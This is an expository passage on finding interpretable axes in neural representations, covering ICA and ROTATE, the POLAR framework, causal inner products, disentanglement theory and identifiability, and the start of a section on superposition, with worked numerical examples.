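Tests with people also favour ICA, though by a smaller margin. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, asked three annotators to find intruders at both ends of 512 axes. The annotators succeeded 42% of the time with ICA axes and 31% with the vectors' native axes, where guessing would give 20%. Most ICA axes seem to have a meaning at only one end, so Musil and Mareček expected a score of at most around 50%. Roughly 160 of the ICA axes had no distinct end, and Musil and Mareček suspect that these are mostly noise. Some of the coherent axes were strangely narrow, such as one that grouped basketball scores and another that grouped the surnames of famous people called David. People can name these axes, but probably nobody would have listed them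 as basic qualities. They seem to reflect the news articles the vectors were trained on.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on vectors for seven languages, each trained on its own text, and then used translations to pair axes whose values were correlated. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals appeared in all seven, while PCA axes matched poorly. They found similar matches between word vectors, the language model BERT and several image models.

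These examples make the match look better than it is for the full set of axes. When the researchers used the paired axes to translate English words into five other languages, the correct word came first 19% of the time, compared with 85% for a linear map fitted to known translations and 1% for PCA. On a second collection of vectors, which other researchers had already aligned across languages, ICA reached 43%. Some axes clearly recur, but calling all 300 universal would be an exaggeration.

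ICA's result doesn't depend on the axes it starts from, because whitening removes the original scales and the last step searches over all rotations. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied a different random rotation and scaling to each language's vectors, and ICA's accuracy barely changed, from 19.5% to 18.6%. The accuracy of a method that fits a single rotation between two languages dropped from 85% to 19%. ICA could therefore help compare training runs whose native axes don't match.

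The order and signs of ICA axes are arbitrary. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) flips each axis so that its longer tail is positive, then arranges the axes so that neighbours have similar meanings. For example, one series of neighbouring axes runs from Germany through France and Canada to Australia. This makes the axes easier to browse, but ICA still finds at most one component per dimension, so 300-dimensional vectors yield at most 300 named axes. If the vectors represent more features than that, some will have no axis of their own, which is a reason to learn dictionaries with more directions than the space has dimensions.

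### Rotating the weights of a single neuron

While ICA looks for structure in a large collection of vectors, ROTATE (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*) looks for it in the weights of one MLP neuron, without running the model on any text. A neuron has input weights, which determine what activates it, and output weights, which it adds to the residual stream when active. Multiplying a weight vector $w$ by the model's table of output word vectors, $U$, gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. If the neuron concerns a single concept, a few tokens should have scores far from the rest, which gives the scores high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, a typical neuron from a set already known to encode single concepts had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

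ROTATE turns $w$ into a nearby vector $v$ that maximises

$$\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr) + \cos(v, w)$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant and $\cos(v, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine term stops $v$ from drifting to some unrelated concept. The method then hides the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times per weight vector in the experiments. Each search has its own rotation, so the result is a list of directions within one neuron's weights. It does not provide a new set of axes for the space.

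A language model described each direction in words, then wrote some texts that fit the description and some that did not. For 46% to 71% of the directions, depending on the model and layer, the neuron responded more strongly to the fitting texts. Features from sparse autoencoders passed the same test 33% to 49% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% for the random baseline. The comparison probably favors ROTATE, because those autoencoders model the residual stream and are not designed to decompose neurons. Ordinary ICA software, applied to the weights, did no better than chance.

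Avrahamy and colleagues also removed one direction at a time from a neuron's output weights, fed the resulting vector into the model as if it were a token, and prompted the model to repeat it. The tokens associated with the removed direction became 87% to 90% rarer in the model's answers. Removing a different direction made those tokens 14% to 24% more common on average. This experiment comes closer to showing that the model uses the directions than anything in the word-vector studies, since the model computes with these weights. But it measures what the vector can make the model write in response to an artificial prompt, which may differ from what the neuron contributes on ordinary text.

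### Choosing the names first

Psychology also supplied the idea of starting from a list of names. Osgood and colleagues developed the *semantic differential* to measure what words mean to people. A participant rates a word such as *love* on several seven-point scales whose ends are opposites, such as rivalry and friendship.

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, do something similar with word vectors. Their direction for the scale from cold to hot is the vector for *hot* minus the vector for *cold*. With $N$ pairs of opposites there are $N$ such directions, $d_1, \ldots, d_N$. POLAR describes a word with vector $w$ by numbers $e_1, \ldots, e_N$ such that

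$$e_1 d_1 + e_2 d_2 + \cdots + e_N d_N = w$$

If the directions are the rows of a table $D$, this becomes $D^\top e = w$, and the solution is

$$e = (D^\top)^{+} w$$

The plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that exists even when $D$ is not square.

It would be simpler to take the dot product of $w$ with each direction, but this gives the same numbers only if the directions have length one and stand at right angles. Take the axes (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are about 53 degrees apart, and build a vector from 2 of the first and 1 of the second:

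$$2 \times (1,\ 0) + 1 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8)$$

Its *projections* on the axes are the dot products:

$$(2.6,\ 0.8)\cdot(1,\ 0) = 2.6$$

$$(2.6,\ 0.8)\cdot(0.6,\ 0.8) = 1.56 + 0.64 = 2.2$$

But its *coordinates* are 2 and 1, the amounts of each axis that went into it. Each projection also includes 0.6 of the other coordinate, because 0.6 is the dot product of the two axes. To get the first coordinate, we take the dot product with (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the second axis. This gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.

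A vector's projection onto an axis depends only on the vector and that axis, but its coordinate along the axis also depends on all the other axes. If we replace the second axis with (0, 1), the first coordinate of the same point becomes 2.6 instead of 2, even though the first axis hasn't moved. Similarly, a word's POLAR value for cold–hot can change when someone adds a pair such as *soft* and *hard* to the list.

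### More names than dimensions

If we keep both original axes and add (0, 1) as a third, we can still describe the vector (2.6, 0.8) as 2 of the first axis, 1 of the second and 0 of the third, but also as 2.6 of the first, 0 of the second and 0.8 of the third. There are infinitely many such descriptions, because the second axis is itself 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the third, so we can exchange any amount of it for those two. The pseudo-inverse gives the description whose squared amounts have the smallest sum, which is (1.94, 1.1, −0.08). This description includes a slightly negative amount of the third quality, although we built the vector with none.

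POLAR has more scales than dimensions, since Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 pairs of antonyms on 300-dimensional vectors. Infinitely many values on a given scale would therefore fit a word's vector, and POLAR selects one by a rule unrelated to meaning.

With far fewer than 300 pairs, the coordinates are unique, but the axes don't span the space, so the pseudo-inverse finds the closest vector they can form and drops the rest. Near 300 pairs, the method breaks down because the axes barely span the space, and points in poorly covered directions get huge coordinates that almost cancel out. For example, with the nearly parallel axes (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), the point (0, 1) has the coordinates −9.95 and 10, even though its distance from the origin is only 1. Mathew and colleagues found the results near 300 so unreliable that they left them out of their plots. Adding many more pairs helps because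 other axes then cover the poorly covered directions.

They tested whether simple classifiers and analogy methods still worked with the 1,468 new values in place of the original 300. Two established sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe, gave these accuracies:

| Task | word2vec | With POLAR | GloVe | With POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey news | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
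| Atheist or Christian posts | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
| Type of question | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Word analogies | 0.740 | 0.704 | 0.751 | 0.727 |

The losses are small, which matters to anyone who wants to use these vectors in practice. But the scores provide almost no evidence that the names are right. Once the directions span the space, the 1,468 values contain all the information in the original 300, and the same would be true if the directions came from 1,468 pairs of unrelated words.

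A test with people is more informative. For each of 100 words, three annotators saw ten scales: the five with the largest POLAR values, positive or negative, and five from the bottom half of the ranking. Each annotator chose the five that best characterised the word. The annotators' top choice was among POLAR's five 87.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All five choices matched for only 8.6% of words, compared with about 0.5% by chance, though the annotators agreed with one another on only 2.4 scales on average.

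So POLAR usually finds at least one scale that people consider relevant. But the annotators judged only whether a scale was relevant, not whether POLAR put the word in the right place on it. Some of the top scales are also puzzling. Those for *phone* include fix–science and dumb–philosophical, along with mobile–stationary and ear–eye.

### Right angles depend on the inner product

Projections and coordinates would agree if the axes were at right angles, and whether they are depends on how we measure angles. An *inner product* is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, and lengths and angles follow from it. The dot product is one such rule. Another is

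$$\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top M v, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

Under this rule, the axes (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each have length 1, and their inner product is 0. The projections of (2.6, 0.8) onto them become 2 and 1, the same as its coordinates along these axes. For any basis, some inner product makes the axes orthogonal, so "these two concepts are orthogonal" is an empty claim unless there is an independent reason to prefer a particular inner product.

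A language model's output does not supply one. In its last step, the model takes the dot product of a context vector $\lambda$ with an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, we can choose any invertible table $A$ and any constant vector $\gamma_0$, replace $\gamma(y)$ with $A(\gamma(y) - \gamma_0)$, and replace $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$. The new score is

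$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)\cdot A(\gamma(y) - \gamma_0) = \lambda\cdot\gamma(y) - \lambda\cdot\gamma_0$$

The last term adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. However, the angles between the output vectors can change to almost anything.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, respond by choosing the inner product based on meaning. Two concepts are *causally separable* if one can vary freely without the other, as a word's language can vary without the gender it refers to. Their *causal inner product* is one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. It also matches the vector added to change a concept with the vector used to read it, which are otherwise different objects. The usual estimate amounts to whitening the output word vectors, much as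 ICA does in its second step.

This is a principled choice, but it makes orthogonality hard to use as evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. High dimensionality explains at least part of this. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so we'd expect even unrelated directions to be nearly orthogonal. A convincing test would need to show that separable concepts are closer to orthogonal than suitable controls.

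The ordinary dot product may still be a reasonable default. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* notes that it sometimes reflects meaning fairly well, although the training objective doesn't single it out. The paper shows that, in a simplified model of language, gradient descent alone can make the representations of independent concepts nearly orthogonal.

How far to trust angles also depends on where in the network one measures them. An attention head computes a *query* and a *key* vector for each token and compares queries with keys by dot product. Yao and colleagues point out that, in the standard design, multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose doesn't change what the model computes. The angle between two queries therefore depends on an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights. This change doesn't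 affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to doubt angles there.

### Answers to yes/no questions

Another option is to discard the original axes and build a vector from named measurements. A *text embedding* is a single vector for a whole text, which search engines use to find similar texts. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Benara and colleagues (2024) in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions about a text, such as whether it is about sports. Each answer becomes a coordinate, 1 for yes and 0 for no, so every axis has a name from the start.

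This takes many questions, and the results still fall short of ordinary embeddings. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) compared methods by how well their similarity scores correlate with human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A vector of 10,654 answers scored 65.2 on average, and a later method, whose 9,614 questions were more discriminating, scored 77.6. The best ordinary embedding scored 85.9 with 1,024 coordinates. Opitz and colleagues suspect that questions that work for all kinds of text are hard to find.

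Wang and colleagues got closer, to 82.8, by replacing the questions with 500 sample texts and using a text's similarity to each sample as a coordinate. But each axis then has a whole text as its name, and a reader has to guess which aspect of that text matters. These values are projections in the sense used above, and they overlap in meaning because the samples do.

Reading ten thousand answers to find out why two texts are similar is impractical, so Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arrange the questions in levels. They repeatedly divided 6.8 million texts into smaller clusters and had a language model write questions that distinguish each cluster from others. One level has 861 questions, the next 3,462 and the most specific 13,914. To explain a match, the system finds the specific questions answered "yes" for both texts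 and shows the more general questions above them. Using more questions improved performance but gave people more to read, and going from 3,462 to 13,914 questions added a lot of reading for little gain in accuracy.

The answers are less transparent than the questions. For each question, a language model labels 100 sample texts, and a regression model learns to predict those labels from an ordinary black-box embedding. These regression models supply all the answers for a new text, so each named coordinate works much like a probe on the embedding it is supposed to replace. Performance was best when a predicted probability above 0.3 counted as a yes. Oda and colleagues warn that low thresholds can produce a "yes" where a person would say no. Even at 0.5, the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" received a yes for "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?".

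A search engine that ranks texts by these answers computes with named axes. If an engineer changes the answer to "Is it about health?", the ranking can change. But this doesn't change the network that produced the original embedding, and the answers don't explain how the network computed that embedding.

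## Disentangled representations and when data can fix the axes

A more ambitious approach than rotating a trained network's space is to train a network whose axes line up with the properties that vary in its data. Pictures of faces, for example, vary in head angle, skin brightness and hair length. Researchers call such properties *factors of variation*, and a *disentangled representation* has a separate axis, or block of axes, for each one. Most methods try to learn such a representation from unlabelled data. This can only work if the factors are *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine them, apart from harmless changes such as reordering.

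### One factor per coordinate

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, use a strict definition, on which each unit responds to changes in one factor and hardly at all to changes in the others. This combines demands that a representation can meet separately:

- **Modularity.** Each coordinate carries information about at most one factor.
- **Compactness.** A single coordinate is enough to capture each factor.
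- **Explicitness.** A linear probe can read every factor.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, turn these demands into scores. They fit a probe that predicts the factors from the coordinates, and record how important coordinate $i$ is for predicting factor $j$. They scale these importances $R_{ij}$ so that they add up to 1 for each factor. Dividing $R_{ij}$ by the total importance of coordinate $i$ gives $P_{ij}$, the share of that coordinate's importance that goes to factor $j$. With $K$ factors, the *disentanglement* of coordinate $i$ is

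$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

This is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. *Completeness*, C, applies the same formula to the importances of all the coordinates for one factor. *Informativeness*, I, is 1 minus the probe's error. Eastwood and colleagues added a score for *explicitness*, E, which is highest when the simplest probe does as well as any more complex one.

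In the animal example, a probe recovers size as 0.8 times the first unit plus 0.6 times the second. If size and danger vary independently and by the same amount, the importances are 0.57 and 0.43 for size, and 0.43 and 0.57 for danger. D and C are both about 0.015, close to the minimum, even though a linear probe recovers both factors perfectly, which makes I and E equal 1.

Different combinations of scores leave different ambiguities. If I and E are both 1, the coordinates match the factors up to an invertible linear map, which doesn't single out any axis. If D, C and I are all 1 with a linear probe, and there are as many coordinates as factors, the coordinates are the factors up to order and sign. With the same scores but a suitable nonlinear probe, each coordinate might also be a distorted version of its factor, such as the cube of size.

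### A block of axes per factor

Some factors don't fit on a single axis. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, allow for this by defining disentanglement in terms of changes to the world. Their example is an object on a grid that can move sideways, move up or down, or step around a circle of hues. If it leaves the grid at one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. All the changes of one kind form a *group*, a set of changes that one can combine and reverse. A representation is disentangled if its space splits into subspaces so that each group acts on its own subspace and leaves the others alone. For two groups, this means

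$$(g_1, g_2)\cdot(v_1, v_2) = (g_1\cdot v_1,\ g_2\cdot v_2)$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are changes from the two groups, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the parts of the vector in the two subspaces.

Because the grid wraps around, its columns form a loop. With $N$ columns, a natural representation of column $x$ is the pair $\cos(2\pi x/N)$ and $\sin(2\pi x/N)$. A sideways step rotates this pair by $360/N$ degrees. Column, row and hue then each take a block of two coordinates, and any rotation of the axes within a block is acceptable.

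The definition also excludes some separations that people might expect. Rotations in three dimensions don't split into three independent groups, because turning an object by 90 degrees around one axis and then another gives a different result if the order is reversed. A disentangled representation therefore has to keep these rotations in one block.

However, the definition takes the list of groups as given. The grid world also splits into just two groups, position and hue, and it even splits in ways that mix the two. Suppose there are as many hues as columns, and the basic changes are "one step right" and "one step right plus one step in hue". Together they can produce every combination of column $x$ and hue $c$. In the coordinates $x - c$ and $c$, the first change affects only $x - c$ and the second affects only $c$, but nobody would think of $x - c$ as a basic quality. Higgins and colleagues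 consider such mixtures unnatural, but leave finding the natural groups to future work.

### Why β-VAE can line up its axes

An *autoencoder* has an encoder that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the input from them. In a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), the encoder gives each coordinate $j$ a mean $\mu_j$ and a noise level $\sigma_j$. The decoder receives a random value $z_j$ from the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. Training a β-VAE maximises

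$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr] \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \bigl(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\bigr)$$

The first term rewards the decoder for rebuilding the input $x$ accurately from the noisy values. The sum, including the factor of ½, is a penalty for departing from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A coordinate with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every input adds no penalty but carries no information. To carry information, a coordinate needs a mean that varies between inputs and noise small enough not to obscure the variation, and both increase the penalty. Reducing $\sigma_j$ to 0.1, for example, adds a weighted penalty of 1.8β even if the mean is zero.

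An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Higgins and colleagues raised β, to as much as 250 for photographs of celebrities. Separate coordinates then controlled head angle, emotion and hairstyle, whereas an ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender. Raising β can make the rebuilt images blurrier.

It isn't obvious why this happens, because most of the objective doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the encoder's output and have the decoder undo the rotation, the images don't change, and neither does the standard multidimensional bell curve, which is perfectly round. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces the effect to the noise. The encoder sets one noise level per coordinate, so it can stretch the cloud of noise along an axis but can't tilt it.

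Suppose changing the head angle by one unit changes the pixels by 10, changing the brightness by one unit changes them by 2, and these changes are at right angles in pixel space. With one coordinate per factor, noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5 each add a squared error of 1, and the noise part of the penalty is 2.13. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, each coordinate changes both factors, and noise of $\sigma$ in either coordinate adds a squared error of $52\sigma^2$. Keeping the total error at 2 with the smallest penalty then requires both noise levels to be about 0.14, which raises the noise part of the penalty to 2.97, so training favours the unrotated axes.

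This preference depends on how each change affects the pixels, not on the concepts involved. If both changes had the same effect on the pixels, the ideal cloud would be round and no rotation would be better than any other. Rolínek and colleagues show that the mechanism pushes the coordinates towards changing the image in locally orthogonal ways, much like PCA. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) similarly concludes that the axes align with factors that make distinct contributions to reconstruction. Human-named factors may or may not meet this condition. One coordinate that β-VAE learned from the celebrity photographs runs from elderly men to younger women, so it mixes age with gender.

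Raising β has another drawback. In tests on simple shapes, *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) found that it improved modularity but reduced explicitness.

### The impossibility theorem

Unlabelled data can't reveal whether a method has found the right factors, unless we make further assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove this for any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. There are infinitely many ways to mix every factor into every coordinate without changing the distribution of the coordinates or the data. One construction has four steps:

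1. Replace each factor's value with its rank, so that 0.84 means "higher than 84% of cases". The ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each rank with the value that has this rank on a standard bell curve. The cloud of points is now perfectly round.
3. Rotate the cloud so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. A round cloud looks the same after any rotation.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

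Suppose size and danger are already spread evenly between 0 and 1, so step 1 changes nothing. An animal with size 0.84 and danger 0.50 moves to (1, 0) in step 2, to (0.71, 0.71) after a 45-degree rotation, and to (0.76, 0.76) at the end. An animal with size 0.50 and danger 0.50 stays at (0.50, 0.50). The two animals differ only in size, but they differ in both new coordinates. Across all animals, the new coordinates are independent and evenly spread, as size and danger were. A decoder that first undoes the mixing can produce the same pictures from the new coordinates.

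Linear ICA can avoid this problem for non-Gaussian factors because it considers only linear mixtures, and the construction as a whole is nonlinear. Under the theorem, a method can also succeed if its built-in preferences, or *inductive biases*, happen to suit the data. The per-coordinate noise in β-VAE is one such preference, but the pictures alone can't confirm that it suits them.

### Twelve thousand trained models

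Locatello and colleagues also tested how well these preferences work in practice. They trained six kinds of VAE on seven image datasets with known factors. For each kind, they used six regularisation strengths (such as different values of β) and 50 random seeds, which gave more than 12,000 models. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. In many cases, a run with a poor setting scored higher than a run with a good one because it had a luckier seed.

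The researchers could not reliably identify the good runs without labels, using either reconstruction error or any other label-free score they tried. They also tested whether good settings transfer, by taking the settings that scored best in one case and comparing the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. The selected settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, 59.3% when the dataset changed, and 54.9% when both the dataset and the measure changed, which is barely better than a coin flip.

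Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. These negative results might not extend to all methods and data. The datasets are simple, and some methods might do better at regularization strengths other than the six the researchers chose in advance. The scores are also debatable, since *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the measures don't always agree on which representations are disentangled.

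### Extra information that fixes the axes

Several kinds of extra information can rule out the mixtures, but they leave different things undetermined.

| Extra information or assumption | What it can leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| An observed variable, such as the time or a class label, that changes how each factor varies | The order of the factors and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each |
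| Pairs of inputs that differ in few factors | The same, plus any mixture of factors that always change together |
| Sparse, non-negative factors and a cost on activity | The order and scale of the factors |
| Labels for a few factors | Everything about the unlabelled factors |

The observed variable comes from nonlinear ICA, which tries to recover independent factors from nonlinear mixtures. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes how this problem has infinitely many solutions without such a variable. With one, the factors only need to be independent given the variable's value, as *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) explains.

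Suppose, for example, that two factors follow independent bell curves. During the day both have a variance of 1, but at night their variances are 4 and 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the daytime coordinates remain independent, but the night-time coordinates have a correlation of 0.6, so we can detect the rotation. We could not detect it if both variances rose to 4 at night. The variable, here the time of day, must therefore affect the factors differently. Weaker versions of this condition may leave the factors linearly mixed.

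Pairs that differ in only one factor work more directly. The two animals that differ only in size have the mixed coordinates (0.76, 0.76) and (0.50, 0.50). Both coordinates change, so a method that allows only one to change within such a pair will rule out the mixture, even if the pair isn't labeled as differing in size. Locatello and colleagues recommend this kind of weak supervision, along with data that has a time order or comes from interacting with the world.

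In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study sparsity in networks that learn to classify. They assume that the logarithms of the class probabilities are linear in the factors, up to a shared constant. If the network has enough units, the part of its representation that affects the classification is then a linear function of the factors. To fix the individual axes, they also assume that there are exactly as many units as factors, that the factors follow exponential distributions, that the units' activity can't be negative, and that training favours low activity.

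If two independent factors, $a$ and $b$, each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, a unit that measures $a$ has an average squared activity of 2. A unit that measures $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same variance but a higher mean, so its average squared activity is 3. A unit that measures $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ would sometimes be negative, which the assumptions don't allow. Average squared activity is therefore lowest when each unit measures one factor. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, only the combination of sparse factors and non-negative units produced axes that matched single factors, and this took a while to emerge during training. When there are too few units for the factors that matter to the classes, the best network is generally nonlinear, and even the linear guarantee fails.

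Labels are the most direct solution. They give a coordinate a name and a scale, and even a few could help identify the good training runs that label-free scores miss. Training the network with labels builds named concepts into it.

### What next-token prediction recovers

Language models learn to predict the next token, with no labels for the factors behind the text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask whether this is enough to recover them. They assume that a set of discrete concepts $c$, such as topic or tense, generates both the context $x$ and the next token. They then show that the model's final vector $f(x)$ is approximately

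$$f(x) \approx A\,\bigl[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\bigr]_i + b$$

where the list in brackets has one entry for every possible combination of concept values, and $A$ and $b$ are constant. This requires the model to predict perfectly, its output vectors to differ in enough directions, and the text to almost determine the concepts, along with some technical conditions. The vector then represents how probable each combination is given the context, up to a linear map.

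This result is weaker than it may sound, for two reasons. First, $A$ usually isn't invertible. With 27 yes/no concepts there are about 134 million combinations, while a language model's vectors have a few thousand coordinates in most layers, so most of the list can't be recovered from $f(x)$. Second, the theorem doesn't single out the concepts people use. For example, "plural" and "past tense" have four combinations. If we replace "past tense" with "plural or past tense but not both", we get the same four combinations with different descriptions. The list of probabilities is the same apart from its order, so the theorem applies equally well to a concept that nobody has a word for.

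Liu and colleagues tested their theory on 27 concepts, using pairs that differ in only one concept, such as gender. In models from the Llama and Pythia families, each concept's difference vector aligned with that concept's probe and was close to orthogonal to the other probes. This fits the theory but is fairly weak evidence for it, because they trained the probes on the same pairs and even unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in thousands of dimensions. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) starts from a similar linear relationship and proposes unmixing it to recover the individual concepts.

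Other recent papers report similar limits on recovering the underlying variables. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) finds that prediction determines these variables only up to a change of coordinates, and that the parts of the vector that the output weights don't use can vary freely. For models that predict representations rather than tokens, *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that the variables can be recovered up to a linear map plus a constant shift. *DSReg* (2026) describes conditions, with Gaussian factors, under which only a rotation remains undetermined, and argues that no criterion based on the distribution alone can determine it.

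Experiments suggest that transformers may go further than these guarantees. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and the five symbols together determined one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only the tokens. Tracking the probabilities of all combinations of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10, two per process.

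During training, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions, with each process in its own subspace at right angles to the others. A model with 480 coordinates, more than enough to track all the combinations, behaved similarly. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another in ways that separate tracking couldn't capture, the models still learned separate subspaces early on and added dimensions later. Gradient descent on these tasks therefore seems to favour factoring even when accurate prediction doesn't require it.

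Even so, each process gets a block of two dimensions, and no axis within a block is special. Shai and colleagues also used the hidden processes' known probabilities to find the blocks, and nobody has such probabilities for ordinary text. In another artificial task, *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found that token embeddings separated the variables of the hidden process from their values. Neither experiment shows that a large language model divides ordinary text into factors that people would name.

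### Colour, height and weight

There isn't always one right list of factors, although people searching for the right factors assume there is. For example, a screen produces a colour from amounts of red, green and blue, while a designer may prefer to describe it by hue, saturation and lightness. The orange with red, green and blue values (1, 0.5, 0) has a hue of 30 degrees, full saturation and a lightness of 0.5. Raising only blue to 0.5 changes the hue to 0 degrees and the lightness to 0.75. Raising only the lightness of the original orange to 0.75 gives (1, 0.75, 0.5), which changes both green and blue.

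A network with one unit each for red, green and blue is perfectly disentangled if we describe colour by those channels, but entangled if we describe it by properties such as hue and lightness. In their 2018 definition, Higgins and colleagues treat colour as a single block and accept either description within it. Statistics could favour one description if, for example, lightness varied independently of hue in the data but the three channels were correlated, though that might reflect how someone lit and photographed the objects.

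Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the example of a circuit with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance times current gives voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. Temperature and current are enough to describe the circuit, but a unit that tracks voltage is not wrong. The researchers argue that the right list of quantities depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation alone.

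Height and weight raise a different problem, since tall people tend to be heavier. Suppose that we scale both to a variance of 1, and that they have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are then independent. A method that requires independent coordinates could return the sum, which measures overall size, and the difference, which measures heaviness for one's height, but it could never return height and weight. Some identifiability theorems allow correlated factors, but they need other assumptions in place of independence.

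Correlation between factors also distorts the scores. A common measure, the *mean correlation coefficient*, matches each factor with one coordinate and averages the correlations. Suppose one coordinate equals height plus half of weight, and another equals weight plus half of height. This mixture scores 0.89 if height and weight are independent, but 0.98 if their correlation is 0.8, which looks like near-perfect recovery. Joshi and colleagues found false positives of up to 0.97 in their simulations, while DCI disentanglement gave lower scores to representations that did separate correlated factors. DCI disentanglement could also give a perfect score to a representation that had lost nine of ten factors, so a high score is not evidence that a representation captures all the factors.

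### Where people have to decide

Even the strongest label-free guarantees don't determine the order of the coordinates. They may imply that some coordinate measures size, but not which one, so a person still has to name it or supply a label for it. Naming is often the easy part, because someone can vary one coordinate of a VAE and see how the picture changes. For real data, where the true factors are unknown, Klindt and colleagues treat measuring interpretability as a separate step, after recovering the factors up to a linear map and unmixing them.

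Deciding what counts as one factor is harder. Independence doesn't determine whether to describe people by height and weight or by size and build, and a symmetry group doesn't rule out the coordinate $x - c$. People make these choices when they write the labels, choose the task or decide which pairs of examples to collect. A video has a time order even if nobody has chosen the factors, but a method that relies on that order will find whatever varies separately over time, whether or not people have a word for it.

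## How superposition fits more features than dimensions

Rotation, ICA and disentanglement produce at most one axis per dimension, which is too few if a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The argument has four steps:

1. If a linear readout is to measure every feature without interference from the others, the features' directions must be *linearly independent*, which means that no direction is a weighted sum of the others.
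2. A space of $d$ dimensions contains at most $d$ linearly independent directions.
3. The network represents more than $d$ features.
4. So no rotation, or any other linear change of axes, gives every feature its own axis.

To see why step 1 holds, suppose that a third feature has the direction $w_3 = \alpha w_1 + \beta w_2$, and that a reading vector $r$ ignores the first two features, so that $r \cdot w_1 = r \cdot w_2 = 0$. Then

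$$r \cdot w_3 = \alpha\,(r \cdot w_1) + \beta\,(r \cdot w_2) = 0$$

and $r$ ignores the third feature too. Step 2 is a basic fact of linear algebra.

The other premises can be disputed. A network may not need the perfect readout that step 1 describes. If interference changes a reading from 1 to 1.02, the output may hardly change, and a nonlinear function in the next layer can remove small errors that a linear readout cannot. Step 3 is an empirical claim, and testing it requires deciding what counts as one feature. The conclusion rules out a complete set of axes that each measure one feature, but a particular concept can still have a direction, so someone who needs only twenty named axes could accept the whole argument without concern.

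### Superposition and rotated codes

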